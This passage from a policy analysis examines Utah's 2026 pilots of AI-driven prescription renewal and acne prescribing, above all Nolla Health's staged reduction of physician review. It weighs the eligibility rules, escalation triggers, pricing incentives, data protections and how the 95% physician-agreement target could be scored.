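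Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, spoke only for himself when he gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history has often changed.

The Office and the Division replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so in their view it already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and suggested many changes, some of which Doctronic had adopted. They invited the Board to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and recommend experts. They also criticized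 the members for acting outside a public meeting, which they said sidestepped the intent of the state's open meetings law.

This answered the demand for immediate suspension well, since no renewal could yet reach a pharmacy without a physician's approval. But the Board's clinical objection applies mainly to the later phases, when physicians would review renewals only afterward or review only a sample. The agencies could answer that objection only by promising to require evidence of safety before moving to each of those phases.

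The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in the May memorandum, where it considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's complete medical record. It accepted that the record contains information missing from Surescripts, such as laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. For instance, a pharmacy record might show that a patient collected a drug in March but not that a hospital doctor stopped it in April.

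The Office countered that ordinary care often falls short of the Board's ideal. Covering doctors approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth services renew drugs for patients they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization. A strict requirement for records would also exclude some of the patients the pilot is most likely to help. The Office cites one estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

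The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, and the Office openly acknowledged its limits. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, but an AI chat offers neither advantage. Missing records also matter most for long-term illnesses, which are what Doctronic's pilot treats.

Under the Office's compromise, Doctronic would encourage new patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit. Patients could decline both, but the company would record their reasons. Those reasons would be useful data, but recording them would not protect the patients who decline. Their safety would depend mainly on the limits on drugs and on physicians' checks, which become lighter as the pilot advances.

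The Board lost the argument over suspension, but its members' concerns helped persuade the Office to drop flecainide. The Office now says the Board is well placed to point out where a pilot's oversight is "thin". That matters for Nolla too, because its pilot is also meant to move from review beforehand to review afterward.

### Legion Health

In the spring of 2026, Utah approved a second refill pilot, with the psychiatry clinic Legion Health. The clinic's AI renews prescriptions for common conditions such as anxiety and depression, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Only patients whose condition is stable may use it. The software confirms their identity and prescription, asks a few questions about how they are doing, and either renews the drug or connects them with a clinician.

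The Utah Department of Commerce says the software may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) or antipsychotics. It must pass the case to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy. A clinician checks the first 250 requests before they are completed and the next 1,000 afterward, then audits a random sample every month.

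Doctronic's formulary already includes common antidepressants such as sertraline and escitalopram, so Legion's is not entirely new. The main difference is that Legion specializes in psychiatry and has rules for psychiatric emergencies. These rules depend heavily on what patients are willing to tell the software, and patients may be more likely to hide suicidal thoughts than high blood pressure, particularly if they fear losing access to their medicine.

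### August AI and Expect Fitness

The state announced two more pilots alongside Nolla's on 5 October 2026. Vaidya reported that all three could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review. KPCW reported that the Office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two of the state's large health systems, as part of a wider effort to test AI tools and report back.

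August AI makes a health companion app that will authorize routine refills. The Office applies the same general rules to it as to Doctronic and Legion, including a physician's review of each renewal in the first phase.

Expect Fitness offers an online physical therapy program for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder, bowel and womb. Its AI will screen adult women's symptoms and design individual exercise and care plans. Stevens described the pilot as postpartum physical therapy, but the other published descriptions do not limit it to women who have recently given birth. The Office classifies the pilot as a care pathway pilot, like Nolla's.

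Neither pilot had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. It is unclear whether either has started since then.

| Pilot | Task | Patients | Drugs | First-stage check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions | Utah residents with long-term conditions | About 190; no controlled substances | Physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, for the first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Announced January 2026; still in its first phase in July; extension past October 2026 unclear |
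| Legion Health | Renew existing psychiatric prescriptions | Patients in stable condition | Common psychiatric drugs; no controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Clinician reviews the first 250 requests before completion | Approved in spring 2026 for 12 months |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Patients with a physician's existing prescription | Its own formulary; no controlled substances | Physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Not begun by 8 October 2026; current status unclear |
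| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and write the first prescription | Utah adults with mild to moderate acne | Eight topical treatments | Physicians approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy | Began 5 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Assess pelvic floor symptoms and plan exercises | Adult women | None | Clinician reviews the AI's work before it affects care, under the Office's general rule | Not begun by 8 October 2026; current status unclear |

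### What a care pathway pilot adds in risk

A patient who asks for a renewal has already taken the drug, so any allergy or serious side effect may well have appeared. If Doctronic's software misinterprets an answer, the patient still has the original diagnosis, but if Nolla's software mistakes rosacea for acne, it will grade the severity of the wrong disease and choose a drug for it.

Physicians who check Nolla's software also have less independent information than those who check Doctronic's. Doctronic's reviewers can compare the patient's answers with a pharmacy label and the Surescripts record, neither of which came from the chat. Nolla's reviewers rely largely on the app's own scan and questionnaire. If poor lighting hides a nodule, or the patient forgets to mention a bowel disease, the software and the physician may make the same mistake, and the company would then count the case as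 an agreement.

Expect Fitness's care pathway can be risky even though it doesn't involve drugs. Some women with pelvic floor problems need to strengthen the muscles, but others have muscles that are too tense and may get worse with strengthening. A physical therapist can often tell the difference by examining the patient. Software that works from a questionnaire could recommend the wrong exercises or miss a symptom that calls for a doctor.

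Acne has the advantage of being visible, unlike many of the conditions in the refill pilots. Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient refilling lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. It has to rely on what the patient reports. Nolla's software can at least examine the acne visually, and can do so again later to check whether the treatment is working.

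### How far the refill results carry over

Doctronic's pilot offers some useful evidence for Nolla's about the arrangements around the software, which the two pilots largely share. It suggests that a company can verify patients online, send AI-generated prescriptions through ordinary pharmacies and pass difficult cases to physicians. It also suggests that the Office will change a pilot after launch when clinicians raise a specific danger.

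The 91% agreement rate describes a different company's software doing a different job, so it doesn't measure whether Nolla's software recognizes acne, grades it correctly or picks a suitable cream.

Even for refills, the agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because people who ask for a renewal are usually already taking the drug and most requests should be approved. If physicians would approve 90% of all requests, a program that approved every one without reading it would agree with them 90% of the time. An overall rate can hide how the software handles the few requests that should be refused, which is the important test. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report how often its software matches physicians' decisions separately for approvals and refusals, which would help. Nolla's results could have the same weakness, because most people who download an acne app probably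 do have acne.

Utah has already allowed a pilot whose supporting evidence came from a different task. Before launch, Doctronic relied on a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its software and the clinicians reached the same top diagnosis 81% of the time. But the pilot covered refills and did not let the software diagnose anyone. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in its full title. Bressman's objection is also persuasive for Nolla, because a company can test its software on past cases, or alongside a doctor who makes the real decision, before anyone relaxes a rule.

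The five-month results also come entirely from the phase in which a physician checked every renewal first. They give some idea of what the software would have approved alone, but they cannot show how many mistakes would reach patients, or how quickly anyone would notice, once physicians checked only afterward.

Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who advises the Office, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns about scope creep. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello said that people approve one use of AI and soon find they have accepted "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare" than they intended. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months. Even good refill results could not have justified that step by themselves, so the case for Nolla's pilot depends on evidence about its own software and about acne.

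## Nolla Health and the path from face scan to prescription

Nolla sold prescription acne care before Utah let it automate the prescribing. Luis Wenus, Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger launched the company in Norway in 2024, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). In September 2025 it opened its New York headquarters and began offering acne care in more than 40 US states for $59 a month. Nolla Health (2025) announced the move together with $4.5 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. SNÖ Ventures and Diede van Lamoen, who founded the health software company Commure, also invested.

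The company said it had by then treated more than 50,000 patients abroad. Athletech News reported that it had treated them in Norway within six months, in which case they would make up almost 1% of the country's population. Simplify's *Nolla Health*, a profile on a job site, lists 55,000 patients but no more than ten staff. Fifty thousand patients in six months would be about 275 new patients a day, far too many for such a small company to examine unless it relied heavily on software or outside clinicians. "Treated" may include people who scanned their faces and got advice but no drug. The figure is good evidence that people want the app, but weaker evidence that Nolla has long experience prescribing.

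Sunil reported that Wenus, the chief executive, says growing up with a doctor in the family showed the value of having medical help within reach. Zaid Fadul, the chief medical advisor, appears to be a fellow of the American Academy of Family Physicians, based on the credentials listed by ASCO AI in Oncology. Fadul also belongs to the physician team overseeing the Utah pilot, which is a reason for caution because Nolla's own advisor helps supervise its product. The lack of a dermatology credential on the ASCO list is a lesser concern, since family doctors treat a lot of acne.

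Athletech News reports that subscribers to the $59 service scan their skin daily, a clinician reviews the treatment plan, and the company ships them topical drugs. A pharmacy mixes some of these drugs to order, a practice called compounding. The first stage of the Utah pilot is fairly close to what Nolla does elsewhere, since in both, software proposes a treatment and physicians approve it. The agreement matters mainly because it lets Nolla move past that stage.

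### What Nolla means by an "end-to-end AI doctor"

Nolla describes its larger goal as an "end-to-end AI doctor", meaning one service that handles diagnosis, treatment, prescription and follow-up. BeautyMatter described the company's product in those terms in 2025, although with clinicians overseeing the AI. In ordinary care, an acne patient might get the diagnosis from a dermatologist, the drug from a pharmacy, and the follow-up at another appointment three months later, if at all.

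Having everything in one app helps medically because the software can compare a patient's face in week eight with the same face in week one, which a dermatologist working from memory and brief notes may find hard. The disadvantage is that fewer outsiders see the case, so a mistake the app makes at the start may carry through every later step. A new doctor at a follow-up visit might question the original diagnosis.

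Nolla Health gives its reason for starting with acne in the App Store description of an older product, *Nolla Acne*, where it calls acne treatment medically "a solved problem". In its view, effective drugs already exist, and what remains is to match them to the patient and guide the patient through treatment. This is too optimistic about severe acne and scarring, but it describes many mild cases fairly. It also explains why Nolla thinks software that chooses among existing drugs can do most of a doctor's work in treating acne.

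Nolla's AI currently treats only acne in Utah, with eight drugs, but the company wants to expand. Fadul told KSL that Nolla is exploring birth control, hopes to treat acne in patients as young as 13 if the data support it, and sees promise in conditions that doctors diagnose with a test, such as urinary tract infections and influenza. The current agreement permits none of this. Birth control would be the biggest change, because a photograph cannot show whether the pills are safe for a patient.

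### One patient's path through the app

Maria, a hypothetical patient, is 24 and lives in Provo. She has had blackheads and red bumps on her cheeks for a year. She downloads Nolla Derm, subscribes, and begins the process Nolla described in a blog post, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes.

The app first uses proof of identity that Maria supplies to verify her name and age. This protects against a 16-year-old signing up as an adult and ensures that the prescription carries the name of the person who will use it.

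Maria then gives informed consent. No medical information is exchanged at this step, but the app records that she agreed to take part. For her consent to be meaningful, she has to understand that software will choose her drug, and that in the later stages a physician may review the choice only after she has started using the drug, or not at all.

Maria then fills out a questionnaire covering her personal details, medical history and family history. Her answers become structured data, meaning fixed fields such as "pregnant: no" that a program can act on reliably. A form's weakness is that it collects only answers to its questions. Maria might mention to a dermatologist in passing that the bumps began soon after she started using a steroid cream, which can cause an acne-like rash. The app would need a question about steroid creams to collect that information.

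Maria then scans her face from five angles. KSL described the input as photographs in different lighting, which is compatible with a five-angle scan. Side views show the jaw and temples, where acne is easy to miss from the front, and changing the light can reveal a lump that looks flat in a single picture. TechSpot puts the scan before the medical form, but the order makes little difference because the software can't recommend anything without both.

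The software uses these images to map Maria's skin, identify the problem, rate how oily her skin is and score the severity of her acne. Suppose she scores 2.6, between mild and moderate. That is below the cutoff of 3.5, so she can continue.

The software then combines the score with her medical answers and picks a treatment. For Maria, this might be tretinoin cream at night, with instructions to start slowly because it can irritate the skin. The app produces a personalized plan and, "if appropriate", an initial prescription. Nolla says the whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

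In the pilot's first stage, Maria may have to wait longer than that for her cream, depending on how quickly the physicians approve it. Wenus's promise of personalized treatment "in minutes" fits the later stages better.

After approval, the prescription goes to a local pharmacy, or the treatment goes directly to Maria, according to KSL. A pharmacist who knows what else she takes could still catch a problem, but that is less likely if the pharmacy has never served her before.

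Maria then checks in through the app every week, and she either continues or moves to one of Nolla's clinicians. Weekly contact is far more frequent than in ordinary acne care, but the check-ins in the first few weeks are little help in judging whether the drug works, because topical drugs work slowly and tretinoin can make acne look worse at first. They are more useful for catching irritation, an allergic reaction, or overuse.

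When her tube runs out, Maria needs either more of the same drug or a different one. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the pilot covers refills as well as first prescriptions. Changing treatment seems to involve a person, since Fadul says that patients who do not get the results they want go to a clinician. This is sensible because, if the first treatment failed due to a wrong diagnosis, the software that made the diagnosis is poorly placed to choose the second treatment.

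### A fixed menu of treatments

According to Nolla's statements in ASCO AI in Oncology, the software uses the face images and structured clinical data to select from preapproved treatment pathways. Its main technical limit is that it cannot write an open-ended prescription or devise its own treatment.

The limit rules out several errors that a general chatbot could make if it wrote prescriptions as free text. Such a chatbot might invent a drug, misplace a decimal point in the strength, or give directions meant for a different product. A patient might also talk it into prescribing something unsuitable. If Nolla's limit works as the company describes, Maria cannot get isotretinoin whatever answers she gives, because no pathway contains it.

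Having only eight treatments also makes the system much easier to check in advance. There are eight ways to prescribe one and 28 ways to prescribe two together, or 36 in all. Different strengths and directions would add to the total, and many of the pairs would make no sense. A dermatologist could still read through every permitted combination in an afternoon and strike out the bad ones, which nobody could do for everything a chatbot might write.

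Limiting the software to eight drugs does not ensure that it picks the right one. If Maria's bumps are not acne, the right choice may be none of them. Fadul told ASCO AI in Oncology that people rightly worry about medical AI that nobody can control, and that Nolla built this program "to be the opposite". The fixed list is a good answer to the fear that the software might do something bizarre, but the more ordinary risk is that it will prescribe a reasonable acne cream to someone who should not have it.

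Nolla's public description leaves open whether the software gets from the scan to a pathway by fixed rules, such as "if the acne is moderate and the patient has no allergy and is not pregnant, use this pathway", or with a model trained on past cases. The difference matters because physicians can inspect fixed rules line by line, but can judge a trained model only by testing it on many patients. The earlier step of reading the photographs almost certainly relies on a trained model, so the software needs testing in either case.

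### The formulary, exclusions and escalation triggers

Schedule B of the agreement specifies which drugs the software may prescribe, whom it must exclude and when it must escalate. The Office's public answers name only tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but the schedule also lists the other five treatments and the strengths.

The Office and the press have described most of the conditions that should stop the software or bring in a clinician, but one, a rule for uncertain cases, comes from a weaker source. According to a summary from the news aggregator Ground News, reposted by Responsibility2nd (2026) in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, the system must hand over a case if it cannot "confidently select a treatment".

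| Condition | What should happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score above 3.5, or nodulocystic acne | Block or escalate | The Office |
| Patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has organ impairment | Block or escalate | The Office |
| Known reason to avoid one of the drugs | Block or escalate | The Office |
| Patient needs a drug that is not topical | Nolla's clinicians take over | KSL |
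| Software cannot confidently select a treatment | A doctor takes over | Responsibility2nd |
| Patient does not get the results they want | A clinician takes over | KSL |
| Patient wants a doctor | Patient messages a licensed physician in the app, at no extra cost | ABC News |

"Block or escalate" lets Nolla either turn away patients its software can't treat or send them to a doctor, and the choice may matter a great deal to them. A woman with painful nodules who reaches a doctor through the app has benefited from the pilot. If the app turns her away, she has spent time and possibly money and still has to find a dermatologist, and she might give up. Escalation is clearly better for severe acne, which can scar while a patient waits.

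The confidence rule may be the most useful of these triggers, because it could catch problems nobody thought to list, but it is also the hardest to set. If the software escalates only when its confidence is very low, many doubtful cases will go through without a physician's review. Escalating whenever confidence is slightly low would send nearly everyone to physicians and save them little time, which is roughly the complaint the Office's director made about Doctronic's refill software.

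The software's confidence must also match its accuracy. When it assigns 90% confidence to each of a group of diagnoses, about nine in ten should be correct. Image software can be badly overconfident when a condition was rare in its training data, because it may assign high confidence to a similar condition that was more common in that data. According to Athletech News, Nolla trained its AI on more than a million cases across 1,600 conditions. That should help with unfamiliar rashes, but only testing can show how well the software performs.

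### Where the path can fail

Poor photographs are the simplest way for the process to go wrong. Makeup can cover redness, a beard can hide the jaw, and many phones smooth skin automatically. Any of these could make moderate acne look mild, or severe acne look moderate enough to qualify. The five angles are the main safeguard, since a lump hidden from the front may show from the side. The confidence rule should catch pictures that are too dark or blurred to read. Neither safeguard helps much when a photograph is clear but makes the acne look milder, and a physician reviewing the case will see the same photograph.

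Wrong answers about pregnancy or allergies are harder to detect, because nothing in a face scan would contradict them. Some patients will not know they are pregnant, and others may answer "no" to get their cream, realizing that a "yes" would end the process. The direct safeguard is to exclude these patients, which works only if they answer truthfully. It would be worth repeating the pregnancy question at a weekly check-in, because a patient who answered correctly in October may be pregnant by December.

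The short formulary protects these patients better than the questionnaire does. Doctors advise against topical tretinoin in pregnancy largely as a precaution, and they commonly consider azelaic acid acceptable. A mistaken "no" would be more worrying if the eight treatments included tazarotene, a drug related to tretinoin whose US label rules out use during pregnancy, and it could be disastrous if they included oral isotretinoin.

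Allergies and other medicines raise a similar problem, but here an outside record could help. Doctronic's software compares what patients report with the pharmacy records in Surescripts. ABC News, KSL and TechSpot don't mention such a check in their accounts of Nolla's app. The check would matter less for creams than for blood thinners, but it could still show, for example, that another doctor has already prescribed the patient isotretinoin, in which case adding a drying cream would be a bad idea.

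Mistaking another condition for acne is a more serious failure, because every later step depends on the diagnosis. The software has to rule out acne or at least escalate the case as uncertain. In the first stage, the physicians who approve each prescription may catch an error the software misses. After that, the main safeguard is that a patient who fails to improve reaches a clinician through the check-ins, which could take months. Sometimes the mistake may stay hidden because the treatment works. Azelaic acid also treats rosacea, so a patient whose rosacea was misdiagnosed as acne could get better and never learn of the error.

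The check-ins are therefore very important, but they work only for patients who keep doing them, and many probably won't. Jeremias (2026), in *Acne Treatment Adherence Ranges From 6% to 84% in Real-World Studies*, reported on a systematic review of 26 papers about how patients use acne treatments in everyday practice. The range is wide partly because researchers defined adherence differently. More objective measures, such as refill records, suggested that a substantial share of patients stop early. The reasons included cost, side effects and slow results.

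Two of those reasons are also reasons a patient may need help. Someone whose skin is burning, or whose acne has not improved after six weeks, may delete the app instead of reporting the problem. The software could not distinguish this patient from one who got better and lost interest. Free messaging with a physician makes it easier to ask for help, but the patient has to start the conversation. A stronger safeguard would be for a person to contact anyone who misses two or three check-ins, or for the app to withhold a refill until the patient completes one. However, withholding refills could interrupt treatment for a patient who is doing well and has just been busy.

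### What $4.99 a month buys

Nolla charges participants $4.99 a month, which covers the scan, the treatment plan, any prescription, weekly check-ins and messages to a physician. Nolla calls this a discounted rate and advertises treatment "from" $4.99, according to ABC News, so the price may not last and may not be the same for every part of the service.

A full year at this rate costs $59.88, about what Nolla charges for one month of its ordinary service. Responsibility2nd contrasts it with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatology visit, which would cover two and a half to five years in the app. The comparison slightly overstates Nolla's advantage, because a dermatologist can also check a suspicious mole during the visit, prescribe pills if creams will not be enough, and treat severe acne, and insurance may pay for part of the visit. But an uninsured adult with mild acne who wants a tube of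 tretinoin would still save money with Nolla.

The drug probably costs extra. KSL and TechSpot both describe the $4.99 as the price of the subscription or the app, and neither lists medication as included, while the $59 service ships treatment to the patient. A tube of generic tretinoin usually costs considerably more than $4.99, so Nolla would lose money on many patients if it included the drug at that price. Patients may want to ask what the pharmacy will charge before they join, because that may well be the largest part of the bill.

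Even without counting the drug, the fee is unlikely to cover Nolla's costs at first. If a physician earns $150 an hour, three minutes spent on a prescription costs $7.50, which is more than a month's subscription. Five hundred subscribers would bring in about $2,500 a month, hardly enough to run an app with doctors available at all hours. The pilot makes more sense as an investment, because if it goes well, Nolla gains evidence to show other states and a way of prescribing that takes much less of a doctor's time.

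### The incentives to prescribe and to avoid escalation

Nolla has a reason to prescribe in doubtful cases, because people who pay for an acne app expect treatment and may cancel if they are told they don't need a prescription. Ordinary telehealth companies have the same incentive, and so do doctors who want satisfied patients. A flat subscription weakens it somewhat, since Nolla earns the same $4.99 whether the software prescribes one drug, two or none. The incentive would be stronger if the company also earned a margin on drugs it arranged to deliver.

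The pilot could give the company another reason to prescribe, depending on how the state counts progress toward lighter review. Most press accounts give the first threshold as 100 patients, while Sunil and TechSpot give it as 100 prescriptions. If only prescriptions count, correctly turning a patient away does not bring the company closer to the next stage. Counting every completed assessment, with or without a prescription, would be better because the software is also meant to screen out patients who should not get one.

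At this price, though, the incentive to escalate too few cases may be the bigger problem. Every case that goes to a clinician costs Nolla money, and a single ten-minute consultation could use up several months of a patient's fees. As the pilot grows, the company could save a good deal of money by having the software handle slightly more of the uncertain cases itself. Even a team acting in good faith could easily remove some necessary escalations while trying to reduce unnecessary ones. The incentive would reverse if escalated patients moved to the $59 service, because Nolla would then profit from escalating them.

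The agreement limits the danger by requiring Nolla to follow the escalation rules in its protocol, which the company cannot change without the state's signature. That protection depends on how precise the rules are. A severity cutoff of 3.5 leaves little room for interpretation if the scoring method stays the same, but a requirement to be "confident" is vague unless the protocol sets a numerical threshold.

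### Advertising and patients' data

An app that examines people's faces and then recommends products would be valuable to cosmetics companies. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Nolla to advertise to patients who are using its AI only if it clearly labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship or business relationship behind them.

If a moisturizer company paid for a place in Maria's treatment plan, Nolla would have to tell her. The rule applies to any "specific product or service", which on a plain reading includes Nolla's own $59 plan. Labels may not be enough, because Maria has just received medical advice from the app and could easily mistake a sponsored moisturizer on the next screen for part of that advice. A ban on advertising during the medical assessment would have been simpler and safer.

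The agreement is stricter about data. Nolla may not sell patients' data, rent it out or pass it to a third party in any other way, and the ban extends to health information and "derived metadata". The last term is important because a severity score or an oiliness rating could be useful to advertisers even without the photograph that produced it. The agreement allows disclosure in five situations:

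- Cloud and technical companies may receive data if they act strictly on Nolla's behalf and the pilot needs their services.
- Pharmacies, pharmacists and treating providers may receive what they need to fill a prescription or deliver care.
- The Office, the Division and auditors approved by the Office may receive data to evaluate the pilot.
- Nolla may disclose data when a law, court order or subpoena requires it.
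- Patients may direct Nolla to share their data with someone they choose, if they give explicit consent.

Under the exception for auditors, Nolla must remove anything that identifies the patient before sharing individual records for outside validation. Federal health privacy rules count full-face photographs as identifying information, and photographs of the patient's face are the most important part of the record. An auditor who receives only scores and answers can check whether the software followed its rules, but not whether Maria had acne. Cropped images of her cheeks might solve much of the problem, but would make it harder to judge how the acne is distributed across her face.

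The fifth exception, for explicit consent, depends on how Nolla asks. A patient might give explicit consent by choosing to send records to a family doctor or by tapping "agree" on a long screen to get a discount, but the second is much less of a decision.

All of these limits concern sharing data with others, so they do not by themselves stop Nolla from using the scans to train its own software. That training may be one of the main things the company gains from offering the service so cheaply. Nolla must also follow the privacy terms in its protocol, which could restrict training further. The agreement gives patients good protection against a data broker buying their photographs, but patients will need to read the consent screen to find out what Nolla itself may do with the photographs.

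Nolla must also protect the data from theft. It has to keep its testing systems separate from the ones patients use, check that nobody has tampered with its software or information, and update its defenses as threats change. These are standard precautions, but a leak here would be unusually hard to repair because Maria can't replace her face as she could a stolen password or credit card.

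## Three stages of physician review

Nolla's pilot has three stages, each with lighter physician review than the last. The company described them in the blog post that ABC News quoted. The last column of the table assumes that the pilot began on 5 October 2026 and spends the shortest permitted time in each stage.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
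| One | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks | 5 October 2026 |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | Eight weeks | 2 November 2026 |
| Three | No limit announced | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | None announced | 28 December 2026 |

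If Maria, the hypothetical patient from Provo, is the 40th patient, two physicians will review her case before she gets any tretinoin. If she is the 300th, she could use the cream for up to a week before a physician reviews her case. If she is the 900th, there is about a 90% chance that no physician will review her prescription, unless she reports a side effect or the software escalates her case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says she can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a physician at every stage, day or night.

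At the fastest permitted pace, physicians would review every case for the first 12 weeks and only a sample for the remaining 40, so most people who use the software during the pilot could get a prescription that no physician ever reviews.

### The stage the pilot has reached

As of early December 2026, the pilot is probably still in stage one. Stage two could have begun as early as 2 November, but neither Nolla nor the state seems to have announced it. The lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence, because Nolla may not have to publicize the move, although it would have a commercial reason to. Stage three can't begin before 28 December.

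Recruiting patients may delay the pilot more than the four-week minimum does. To treat 100 patients in four weeks, Nolla would need about 25 new eligible patients a week who are willing to let software choose their treatment.

### Conflicting accounts of the stages

ASCO AI in Oncology described the stages differently. It reported that one physician approves each prescription in stage one, a physician reviews cases daily in stage two, and physicians review a sample weekly in stage three.

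The Office's FAQ supports Nolla's version. It requires approval from two independent Utah-licensed physicians at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The FAQ lists these rules for care pathway pilots in general, but Nolla's is the only such pilot that prescribes drugs, so the rules on prescriptions must be meant for it.

Two of the three differences may be reconcilable. Nolla promised reviews "at least weekly", so daily reviews would more than meet the requirement. Weekly samples could add up to 10% over a month. The accounts do contradict each other on the number of physicians in stage one, which the state and the company both put at two. If the safety protocol in Schedule B differs from these summaries on any point, the protocol governs.

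### What Nolla must achieve to advance

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, "including 95% agreement with physicians and zero serious adverse events". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives another target, that the software must not miss any hard stops. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or an acne score above 3.5, that requires the software to block or escalate the case.

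The target for serious adverse events is easy to meet. In drug research, a serious adverse event usually means one that causes death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or something similarly serious. Acne creams very rarely cause any of these. Software that chose among the eight treatments at random would probably treat 100 patients without a serious adverse event, so meeting this target is very little evidence that Nolla's software chooses well.

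The hard-stop target is more informative because the software can fail it without anyone being hurt. If a patient reports that she is breastfeeding and the software still writes a prescription, that is a missed hard stop even if the cream does no harm. But if a patient unknowingly gives a wrong answer about pregnancy, reviewers would not count a missed hard stop because they can't see the error.

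The size of the test is also unclear. The Office requires good results "across hundreds of cases" before a pilot may apply to leave the first stage, but Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients. Both figures could be right if "cases" includes refills, or people who complete an assessment and get no prescription. Otherwise, either the Office's general description is less precise than the actual protocol or Nolla needs more patients than it announced.

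The state can refuse to advance the pilot even if Nolla meets the targets. This discretion is valuable because the same score can reflect very different problems. Five rejections out of 100 prescriptions are little cause for concern if the physicians would have preferred a weaker cream. But if all five patients had rosacea, the state should keep the pilot in stage one even though Nolla has reached 95%.

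If a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure occurs, the pilot must immediately pause the software's independent prescribing and return to full physician review. The Office's FAQ doesn't list a fall in the agreement rate among these triggers. A gradual decline is more likely than a sudden disaster, so the protocol should set a minimum agreement rate for the later stages too.

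### How to count agreement

Neither Nolla's announcement nor the Office's FAQ defines the 95% agreement rate, and the definition could decide whether the software passes.

It is unclear what counts as a physician agreeing with the AI. A dermatologist who would have chosen azelaic acid for Maria might still consider tretinoin a good choice. That case counts as agreement if the physician only has to find the prescription acceptable, but not if the physician would have to have written the same one. Nolla's physicians approve or reject a finished prescription, which suggests the more lenient standard. A physician might also approve the drug but lower its strength, and the protocol needs a rule for whether that counts as agreement.

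Having two reviewers makes the count more complicated. Suppose each physician rejects 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, and they never reject the same one. There are at least three ways to score this result:

| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians must approve | 92% | Fails |
| Each physician's verdict counts separately | 96% | Passes |
| At least one physician must approve | 100% | Passes |

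The first rule is best for a safety test because it counts a doubt raised by either physician. The third rule would be a poor choice for the same reason that the 97% figure from Doctronic's refill pilot is too high.

The rule also affects comparisons between stages. In this example, the score under the strictest rule would rise from 92% to 96% in stage two only because one physician would review each case instead of two. Nolla could appear to have improved without any change to the software. To avoid this, Nolla should report each physician's verdicts separately from the start.

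Two physicians must approve the prescription, so one refusal stops it. The published summaries don't explain what the patient gets next. The physicians might discuss the case, a third might decide, or one of them might write a different prescription. Discussion is often good for the patient, but it would spoil the measurement if Nolla recorded only their joint verdict. The company should keep the verdicts they gave before they talked.

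### What 100 patients can show

Suppose physicians agree with the software in 95 of the first 100 cases. The agreement rate over a very large number of similar cases could be higher or lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. Physicians would object to more than one prescription in ten at the low end of that range and about one in fifty at the high end.

Legion Health's refill pilot has a harder test. Its software must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The table compares the chance of passing each test, assuming each case counts once as an agreement or a disagreement.

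| True agreement rate | Chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases (Nolla) | Chance of exceeding 98% in 250 cases (Legion) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Almost none |
| 95% | 62% | Less than 1% |
| 97% | 92% | 13% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 89% |

Software with a true rate of 90% would pass Nolla's test only about 6% of the time. The test would also fail software with a true rate of exactly 95% about 38% of the time by chance, even though that software should pass.

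Nolla's pilot has a harder medical task than Legion's but an easier test, which is odd. There are reasonable explanations, but they justify a lower agreement target better than they justify reviewing fewer cases. Psychiatric drugs can do more harm than acne creams, physicians have more room to disagree about a first treatment than about continuing an old one, and Nolla also needs approval from two physicians. But Nolla's software has more ways to go wrong than Legion's, so reviewers would need more cases to see how it handles the unusual ones.

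The result also depends on whether Nolla may try again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that missing a benchmark stops a pilot from advancing, but it doesn't say how a company can recover. If Nolla could repeat the test on new groups of 100 patients, software with a true rate of 90% would have about a 16% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The chance would be higher if the company could check its score after every patient and apply as soon as the score reached 95%. The simplest solution is to count every case since launch, or since the last major change to the software.

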